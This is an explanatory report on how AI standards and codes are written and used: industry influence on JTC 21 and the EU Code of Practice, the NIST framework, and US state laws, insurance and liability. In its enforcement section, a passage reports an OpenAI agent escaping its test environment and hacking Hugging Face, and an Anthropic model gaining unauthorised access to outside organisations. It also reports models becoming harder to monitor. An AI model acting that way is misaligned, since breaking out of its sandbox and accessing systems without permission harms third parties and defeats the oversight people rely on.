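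On the public evidence, industry has considerable influence over JTC 21, but nobody has shown that it has captured the committee. For EN 18286, there is fairly good evidence against strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the standards, because the drafters departed from the text that the companies reportedly wanted. Weak capture is harder to rule out, because a company could have softened a dozen clauses in that standard without making it worse than no standard, and outsiders would have no record of who suggested the changes.

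The quality management standard was also one of the easier cases, since Article 17 lists what a provider's system must contain. The drafts on risk management and bias have to interpret words like "acceptable", and a company could gain more from a favourable interpretation there and defend it more easily.

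## Who wrote the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. To fill in the details of those duties, the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice. The experts took comments on the code from hundreds of organisations and also met separately with the companies it was meant for. They did not need any company's consent to finish the text, or the votes of national bodies that a standards committee needs. But the code would have achieved little if the largest developers had refused to sign it.

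### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, chose 13 experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. These groups split the subject into risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

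| Date | Step | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants | |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the opening plenary | |
| 23 October 2024 | The chairs hold their first workshop with model developers | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 14 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 27 days, including Christmas |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 19 days |
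| 10 July 2025 | Final code | |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, find the code adequate | |

The code came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Although it was late, it took just over nine months from the opening plenary, far less time than EN 18286. The chairs saved time partly by keeping the comment periods short, which was hardest on organisations with only one or two people to follow the whole process.

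In a closing message reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings open to every category of participant and over 1,600 written responses. The table combines the European Commission's official account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with approximate numbers from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl.

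| Group | Approximate number | Part in the drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | 13 people | Wrote the text |
| Model developers | Just over 30 companies, 15 of them American | Commented on drafts, joined the general meetings and met the chairs in separate workshops |
| Other organisations, including charities, rightsholders, smaller companies and universities | 350 | Commented on drafts and joined the general meetings |
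| Member states | 27 governments | Discussed drafts with the chairs and assessed the final code |
| AI Office | One Commission unit | Chose the chairs, ran the process and helped assess the result |

### Access to the chairs

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did in number, as developers made up only about 8% of the organisations. But developers had workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, while civil society groups had one of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that by then the organisers would consider only minor changes.

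Participants submitted questions before the general meetings and voted on them online, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments, but the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* says that they could give spoken feedback. Both may be true, because people could apply for a speaking slot. However, the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

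Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the developers' workshops as an addition to the general meetings.

The European Commission had given a better defence before the first workshop. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that developers were the code's main addressees under Article 56 of the AI Act. They would have to carry out the tests and knew which ones were practicable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society.

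That is a good reason to talk to developers separately, but not to keep the conversations from everyone else. The Commission had promised all participants high-level minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received any for the workshops. The workshops also followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so even full minutes might not have shown which company asked for a change.

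The last stage of drafting was the least visible, because the chairs worked on the final text for more than three months after comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, without publishing another draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged that the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version during this time. Their article is an opinion piece by critics of the companies' demands, but if they are right, those companies could object to exact wording that other participants couldn't see.

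### The contractors

The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model developers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

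Earlier reporting said Wavestone had no model developers among its clients. That could be true despite its Copilot work, if the French companies adopting Copilot paid for it. But a consultancy that earns money deploying a developer's product still benefits when the product sells well. Wavestone also sold advice on complying with the AI Act, so its commercial interests didn't all favour a weaker code.

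Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Summarising gave them the most room for influence. If 200 organisations comment on a clause and the chairs read a two-page summary, whoever writes the summary can make a detailed objection look like a passing remark. Nobody has shown that the contractors did this, but comparing the original comments with the summaries would check it directly.

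Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), they cited a clause in the tender that barred contractors whose conflicting interests could harm their work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that ties to technology companies did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission had wide discretion, but he considered the ties politically problematic.

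The campaigners said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors didn't reply to the campaigners. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint.

### What changed between drafts

The chairs don't seem to have replied publicly to the allegations about access, but they did explain some of their decisions. These are the changes with the best public evidence:

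| Subject | Change | Who is known to have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess in the second draft, optional in the third | Google and Microsoft |
| Risks outside the fixed list | Developers must look for further systemic risks under the final code | Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament wanted stronger duties on fundamental rights |
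| Outside evaluation | In the third draft, and still in the final code with exceptions | Industry bodies objected to it |
| Performance indicators | Gone from the third draft | Not clear |
| Checking other people's datasets for copyright problems | "Due diligence" became "reasonable efforts" to get information in the third draft | Google and Microsoft objected to the earlier wording |

The change to how the code treats discrimination is the best documented. Google and Microsoft each sent member states a confidential lobbying paper, and both companies used identical wording to ask for discrimination to become an optional risk. The chairs made it optional in the next draft. A developer then had to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

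According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters argued that companies should be responsible if the applications they build infringe human rights, because a model's developer can't know all the ways others will use it. A company that makes recruitment software knows more about the jobs and applicants than the model's developer does. But if 1,000 companies build on a model that undervalues women's experience, each has to discover the same fault, and only the developer can retrain the model.

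The Act offers some support for each side. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports the critics. But it also requires the risk to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which supports the other side, because much weaker systems can discriminate too.

This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything critics have found in JTC 21, because industry requested a change in writing and the next draft contained a matching one. But the chairs had an independent reason for the change, so the sequence doesn't prove that the lobbying caused it. The Act's definition also leaves room to dispute whether the change moved away from the public interest.

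Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act then protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The final code's fixed list of risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, but still not fundamental rights. Developers must also identify any other systemic risks their model could pose. A careful developer may find that these include discrimination, but the developer makes the first judgement itself.

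Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had also "obtained important concessions" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*).

Industry was less successful on outside evaluation. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that some technology industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The chairs kept them in the final code. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is realistic, because few organisations can test the most capable models, but it gives developers little reason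 to help more evaluators get started.

It is harder to trace why the chairs removed the performance indicators. They wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had removed the indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments instead. A paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, had warned that the second draft risked creating "overly prescriptive" rules. Removing the indicators would have partly met that complaint, but the chairs may also have concluded that fixed indicators would soon be outdated.

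A later dispute over energy data raised the question of who could correct the chairs' text. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. When a member of the European Parliament complained, the Commission replied that it could assess whether the code as a whole was adequate but could not amend particular provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. On this view, the Commission had less control over the code's clauses than over those of a harmonised standard, because it can exclude individual clauses when it cites a standard. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry, which was separate from the one into AI standards, in October 2026 and announced the outcome in *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives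 for energy consumption data* (2026).

### Who signed, and what they got for it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. xAI objected that the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

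Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google and Microsoft had also argued that earlier drafts went beyond the Act, but they signed, so they either got enough of what they wanted or thought that refusing would be worse for them than signing.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, though not the presumption of conformity. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties under the Act but must show that its own methods are adequate. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

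Companies could bargain over the text by threatening not to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. An anonymous civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the developers, and that the drafters therefore had to offer "enough to get them to sign". The American government added to the pressure in April 2025 by sending the Commission a letter criticising the code.

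The only threat civil society groups could make was to leave. Reporters Without Borders left, while others stayed because they feared the text would get weaker without them.

The Commission had some bargaining power too. According to the *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Commission could write common rules if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Developers that pushed too hard for a weak code therefore risked getting rules they had less chance to influence.

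### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market by 2 August 2025, it cannot do so until August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

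In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about two incidents that summer, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

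*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, while both incidents happened during testing. If the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the Commission may have trouble enforcing even a well-written safety commitment when a dangerous ability first appears.

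In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These requests rely on the Commission's powers under the Act, which it can also use against companies that didn't sign the code, such as Meta. If a company did sign, officials can compare its answers with the specific promises in the code. But they still depend heavily on what the developer tells them. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to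 check claims about computing power and test results for itself, and urged the Commission to go beyond asking questions by running its own evaluations and, if necessary, imposing fines and taking models off the market.

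## How do these frameworks come to define what firms treat as safe?

The EU's Code of Practice is only for companies that develop general-purpose models. Far more companies buy AI or build products on it, and they adopt other frameworks, usually for practical reasons. A customer may refuse to buy from a supplier that hasn't adopted one, an insurer may ask about it, or a lawyer may expect it to help in court. A ready-made framework also saves work. A bank checking a new chatbot, for example, could download a list of risks instead of spending months working out what might go wrong.

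The list then influences what the bank's staff look for. If it has a step for leaked customer data but none for bad advice to people in debt, the bank will assign someone to check for leaks but probably no one to check the advice.

### The NIST framework

American lawmakers and companies often turn to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. It has four parts. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them.

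Congress ordered the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. NIST asked for information that July, published a concept paper in December and two drafts in 2022, and held three public workshops. It counted about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and civil society groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The final version came out in January 2023.

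The count doesn't show whose suggestions NIST accepted. Organisations made about 1.7 submissions each on average, so some probably commented in several rounds, which is easier with a full-time policy team. But NIST's staff controlled the text, and NIST posted the comments online. A researcher who suspected a company of weakening a passage could compare its comments with successive drafts, which outsiders can't do for JTC 21's standards.

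In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. Companies can choose which actions to take.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Texas gave this profile a role in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026). Among other things, the act bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company gets 60 days to correct a violation before the state's attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have corrected to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

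The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025), lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in itself. The Texas Legislature's *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act* is narrower. Under the Act, a company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, provided the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or follows another recognised framework.

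Under the Texas statute, a company gets the same protection if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback, neither of which requires a framework, so the NIST clause adds fairly little. But compliance managers are more likely to read a law firm's summary than the statute, and they may adopt the framework expecting broader protection than Texas offers.

The words "most recent version" also mean that NIST can change the Texas safe harbour without a vote in the Texas legislature. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, a company could stop checking for those problems and keep its protection.

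Colorado's safe harbour was better known, but it never protected anyone. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the state's original law required companies using AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. After repeated delays to that law, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

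Colorado's new law gives people information and other rights when an automated tool materially influences a major decision about them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature removed the duty of care, the compulsory risk management programme, every reference to algorithmic discrimination and the affirmative defences. Losing the defences matters less to companies because the duties those defences covered are gone too. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements.

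Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants at least 12 months to comply, or a written policy giving companies a chance to fix violations. Business groups still want legal protection, but in Colorado they are no longer asking to earn it by following NIST.

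### Laws that make developers follow their own rules

California and New York have taken a different approach with the largest AI developers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires each of these developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of them. Another of the ten is the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, which the developer sets itself.

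The framework duty in New York's RAISE Act closely matches California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the language as the same, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. The New York bill also includes a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, so the legislature was openly building on the companies' own format.

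Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce it, and another state office has opened registration for developers (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

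These laws make a promise enforceable without making it stricter, which gives developers a reason to promise less. One developer might promise to have outsiders test every new model, while another promises outside tests only when it considers them useful. If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

Developers can also change their promises without anyone's permission, though both states require them to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause from its statutory framework, much as Anthropic did from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as long as it publicly explained why.

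Both laws also require developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. A body like the Frontier Model Forum can therefore indirectly influence what the law requires of developers. The forum can't bind anyone, but a developer that promises in its framework to follow the forum's advice has to keep that promise.

The argument for starting this way is that legislators don't yet know what to require. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as structured transparency that builds evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Danny Tobey of the law firm DLA Piper said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the California and New York laws "may become a de facto federal standard". If they do, a format that a few developers invented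 in 2023 would apply nationwide before anyone had collected much of that evidence.

### Customers and insurers

A large customer can make a voluntary framework compulsory for its suppliers by writing it into a contract. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST publication on cybersecurity, and to put the same requirement into the relevant subcontracts. A small engineering company can therefore have to follow a NIST document without ever dealing with the government. Any government or large company could do the same with a framework for AI.

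Contracts can also extend a law to companies it doesn't cover. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* predicts that the act will affect many New York businesses indirectly, through their commercial relationships. A bank that uses a frontier model might ask the developer for its framework and then require the bank's own software suppliers to follow parts of it. The bank's lawyers would choose those parts, probably to limit the bank's losses.

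Insurers influence companies through the questions on their application forms. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because its client, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The client agreed to the cancellation. If an insurer asked whether a company followed NIST's AI framework, a company that carelessly answered "yes" could lose its coverage too. It would therefore have a strong reason to follow the framework's steps, or at least to keep records suggesting that it had.

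Insurers can base such a question on IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This page, from a reference publisher for the insurance industry, reproduces the ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover.

### The standard of care in court

People who sue for negligence usually have to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, according to the Legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill. Few judges or jurors know what ordinary care looks like for an AI system, so lawyers on both sides will look for a document that describes it. The injured person can argue that the company skipped a step in NIST's framework, and the company can respond that it followed every step.

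A court can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In 1928, two tugboats lost barges full of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather warnings, but most tug operators didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owners liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that courts ultimately decide what is required. An AI company that follows a framework its whole industry uses could be held liable for the same reason.

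California has written a similar principle into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A state agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but companies don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the agency's chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Failing to follow such a standard doesn't by itself create liability.

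The agency has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so those engineers will help identify standards that their employers may later cite in court. The companies may also pay their own auditors, as they do for ISO certificates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) predicts that if a company follows harmonised standards, an injured person will find it much harder to prove its product defective under the EU's new liability rules. Those rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has tested the prediction yet.

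### Whose risk?

"Risk" can mean risk to the company or to the people its systems affect. For example, recruitment software might wrongly reject 100 qualified women a year. The employer thinks there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €500,000, so its expected loss is €5,000. Fixing the software would cost €40,000. If the employer counts only its own losses, it won't fix the software. The women's lost opportunities affect its calculation only through the small chance that somebody sues.

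ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which companies usually understand as uncertainty about their own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This helps explain why the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

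ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society. But the company also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the standard doesn't prevent it from identifying a harm to applicants and accepting it.

The table lists the standard's clauses beside those of EN 18286. It combines a comparison by Naderi and colleagues with the clause list in CEN's October 2025 draft.

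| Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Management's responsibilities | Clause 5 | Clause 5, with a large overlap |
| Strategy for complying with the AI Act | No equivalent | Clause 4.4 |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General process requirements, with controls the company selects | Clauses 8.3 and 8.4 |
| Data management | Controls in Annex A.7, which the company may select | Clause 8.5 |
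| Monitoring after a system goes on the market | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Clause 9.4 |
| Reporting serious incidents | No equivalent | Clause 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | Part of clause 7.3 |

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap most on leadership, planning and paperwork, and least on individual products. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at how an organisation governs its AI, while an EN 18286 auditor looks at whether the provider's procedures keep a defined set of AI systems in line with the EU AI Act throughout their lives. In the older ISO 9000 vocabulary, "quality" includes meeting customers' requirements, but in EN 18286 it means meeting legal ones, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights.

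The new standard still leaves much to the provider. The draft's annex on consulting people about fundamental rights and estimating a system's effects on them is only informative, so a provider can ignore it. The checklist that Commission officials use to review standards favours requirements on the product over requirements on a company's competence or resources, yet two of the draft's clauses are headed "Resources" and "Competence". A standard supporting Article 17 would be hard to write without such requirements, because the article requires a management system.

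### A hiring system that completes every step

A company can follow every procedure and still get a bad result. An employer might appoint a manager responsible for bias, document its training data, test its hiring system before launch, send the results to a review committee and keep monitoring the system afterwards. If a thousand men and a thousand women then apply, the system could still select 200 of the men and 100 of the women.

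The employer's test had predicted this gap. The committee discussed it, recorded that it considered the gap acceptable and approved the launch.

| Text | Would the system comply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | There is nothing to pass or fail | The employer measured the gap and documented its decision |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The employer could probably keep its certificate | The certificate covers the management system, and the employer sets the criteria |
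| EN 18286 | The procedures might comply | The system itself must also meet the AI Act's other requirements |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, if the employer published an audit and notified applicants | The law requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum |
| The Texas act | Probably, without evidence of intent | Unequal results alone don't prove an intent to discriminate |
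| The US "four-fifths" guideline of 1978 | It would fall short | Women's selection rate is 50% of men's, below the 80% benchmark |

Only the four-fifths guideline sets a numerical threshold that an employer can fail to meet. That failure doesn't settle the matter, because American employment law lets an employer defend unequal results by showing that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business. But the employer must then give a reason that a court can reject, whereas under the procedural texts it has to satisfy only its own committee.

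Colorado now leaves discrimination by AI to laws like these, which are decades older than any AI framework. The women in the example would have a stronger claim under these laws than under most texts written specifically for AI.

The answer is less certain in the EU. EN 18286 is supposed to ensure that each system complies with the Act, so an auditor who saw the test result could object. The Act also requires providers to look for and reduce biases in their data, and to bring the remaining risks down to an acceptable level. Whether a two-to-one gap can be acceptable depends partly on the standards for risk and bias, which JTC 21 has not yet finished.

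### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

When a framework sets no limit on risk, the company usually sets its own. NIST lets each organisation decide its risk tolerance, and California lets frontier developers set their own thresholds. Within a company, that decision may fall to a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

Two employers could buy the same hiring system and set very different limits. One might reject it if women's selection rate fell below 95% of men's, while the other might accept anything above 40%. Both could follow NIST's framework and earn the same ISO certificate. An auditor can check whether each employer kept to its own limit, but would find little in the standard to cite against the 40% limit.

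Many companies won't choose a limit themselves and will accept the one in their consultant's template. If a consultancy gives 300 clients the same spreadsheet with the limit already filled in, it has set a norm for part of the market without a committee, a public enquiry or a vote. A default in a popular testing tool could have the same effect.

Customers can set a stricter limit in a contract, but job applicants aren't customers of the company that sells the hiring system. Courts and regulators can reject a limit, usually after the system has turned applicants away. The limit is therefore likely to reflect the seller's and buyer's interests unless somebody represents the applicants before launch.

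The Joint Research Centre proposes a middle course in which the AI Act's standards would specify both a process and the outcome it should achieve. For example, a provider would choose its own method of human oversight but would have to test whether the method reduced the risk, with real people taking part where necessary. Showing that somebody had the power to overrule the system would no longer be enough.

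### The case for procedural rules

The numbers in the hiring example can have an innocent explanation, so a numerical limit is a less obvious solution than it looks. Suppose the job is driving a forklift and requires a licence, which 400 of the men and 200 of the women have. The system selects half of the licensed applicants in each group, or 200 men and 100 women, so licensed women have the same chance as licensed men. A rule that demanded equal selection overall would force the employer to pass over licensed men or hire women who can't legally drive the forklift.

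A different rule could require equal rates among qualified applicants, but then the employer decides who counts as qualified. The employer could require a driving licence for a job that involves no driving and make the gap disappear from its figures. To catch this, someone has to examine the process and find out why the employer chose the requirement.

Employers can also game a target. To reach the 80% benchmark, the system in the example would have to select 160 women instead of 100. The employer could add 60 women to the shortlist without seriously considering them, which would improve the ratio without changing who gets hired.

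Roth and colleagues use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on a chosen measure but gets worse at what the measure was supposed to represent, or at its main task. They analysed 74 research papers that measured additional properties of AI systems, such as fairness and robustness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve scores on the measure, but only 48 papers examined the effect on other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the measure when building a system. If researchers haven't worked out how to use these measures, a legislature that put one number into law would be taking a considerable risk.

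The problem is greater for catastrophic risks. A hiring system makes thousands of decisions that somebody can count, but a rule against causing a catastrophe can be enforced only after people have died. Before that, regulators can check little except whether the developer ran its tests, secured its models and reported what it found.

Routines also leave records that let people check outcomes later. Even when a company follows a careful procedure, those records can become the best evidence against it. If the employer had never tested its system by sex, the rejected women might not know that the gap existed. Because the employer did test it, they have a dated document showing that the committee knew about the gap and launched the system anyway.

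This works only if someone outside the company can obtain the records. New York exempts developers' safety incident reports from its public records law, and New York and California let developers redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. But developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years, so an investigator with the power to demand them could compare what a company knew with what it told the public.

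## Do firms that sign or certify behave more safely?

Few researchers can demand a company's internal records, so most judge voluntary rules by what they can measure from outside. They can measure the chemical industry unusually well, because American plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they have joined a safety programme.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

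King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the programme the chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, made its members pollute less. They compared members with non-members, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

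Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, membership had no statistically significant effect. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made companies worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better.

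Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, but that total alone doesn't show whether Responsible Care caused the fall. After the programme began, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention towards the companies that stayed out.

Members risked little by ignoring the programme's codes. They set their own targets and graded their own progress once a year, with no outside check required. A board member of the trade association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

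The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the nuclear power industry's self-regulation. The industry's association twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite earlier research that described this arrangement as highly successful at reducing accident risk. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the difference.

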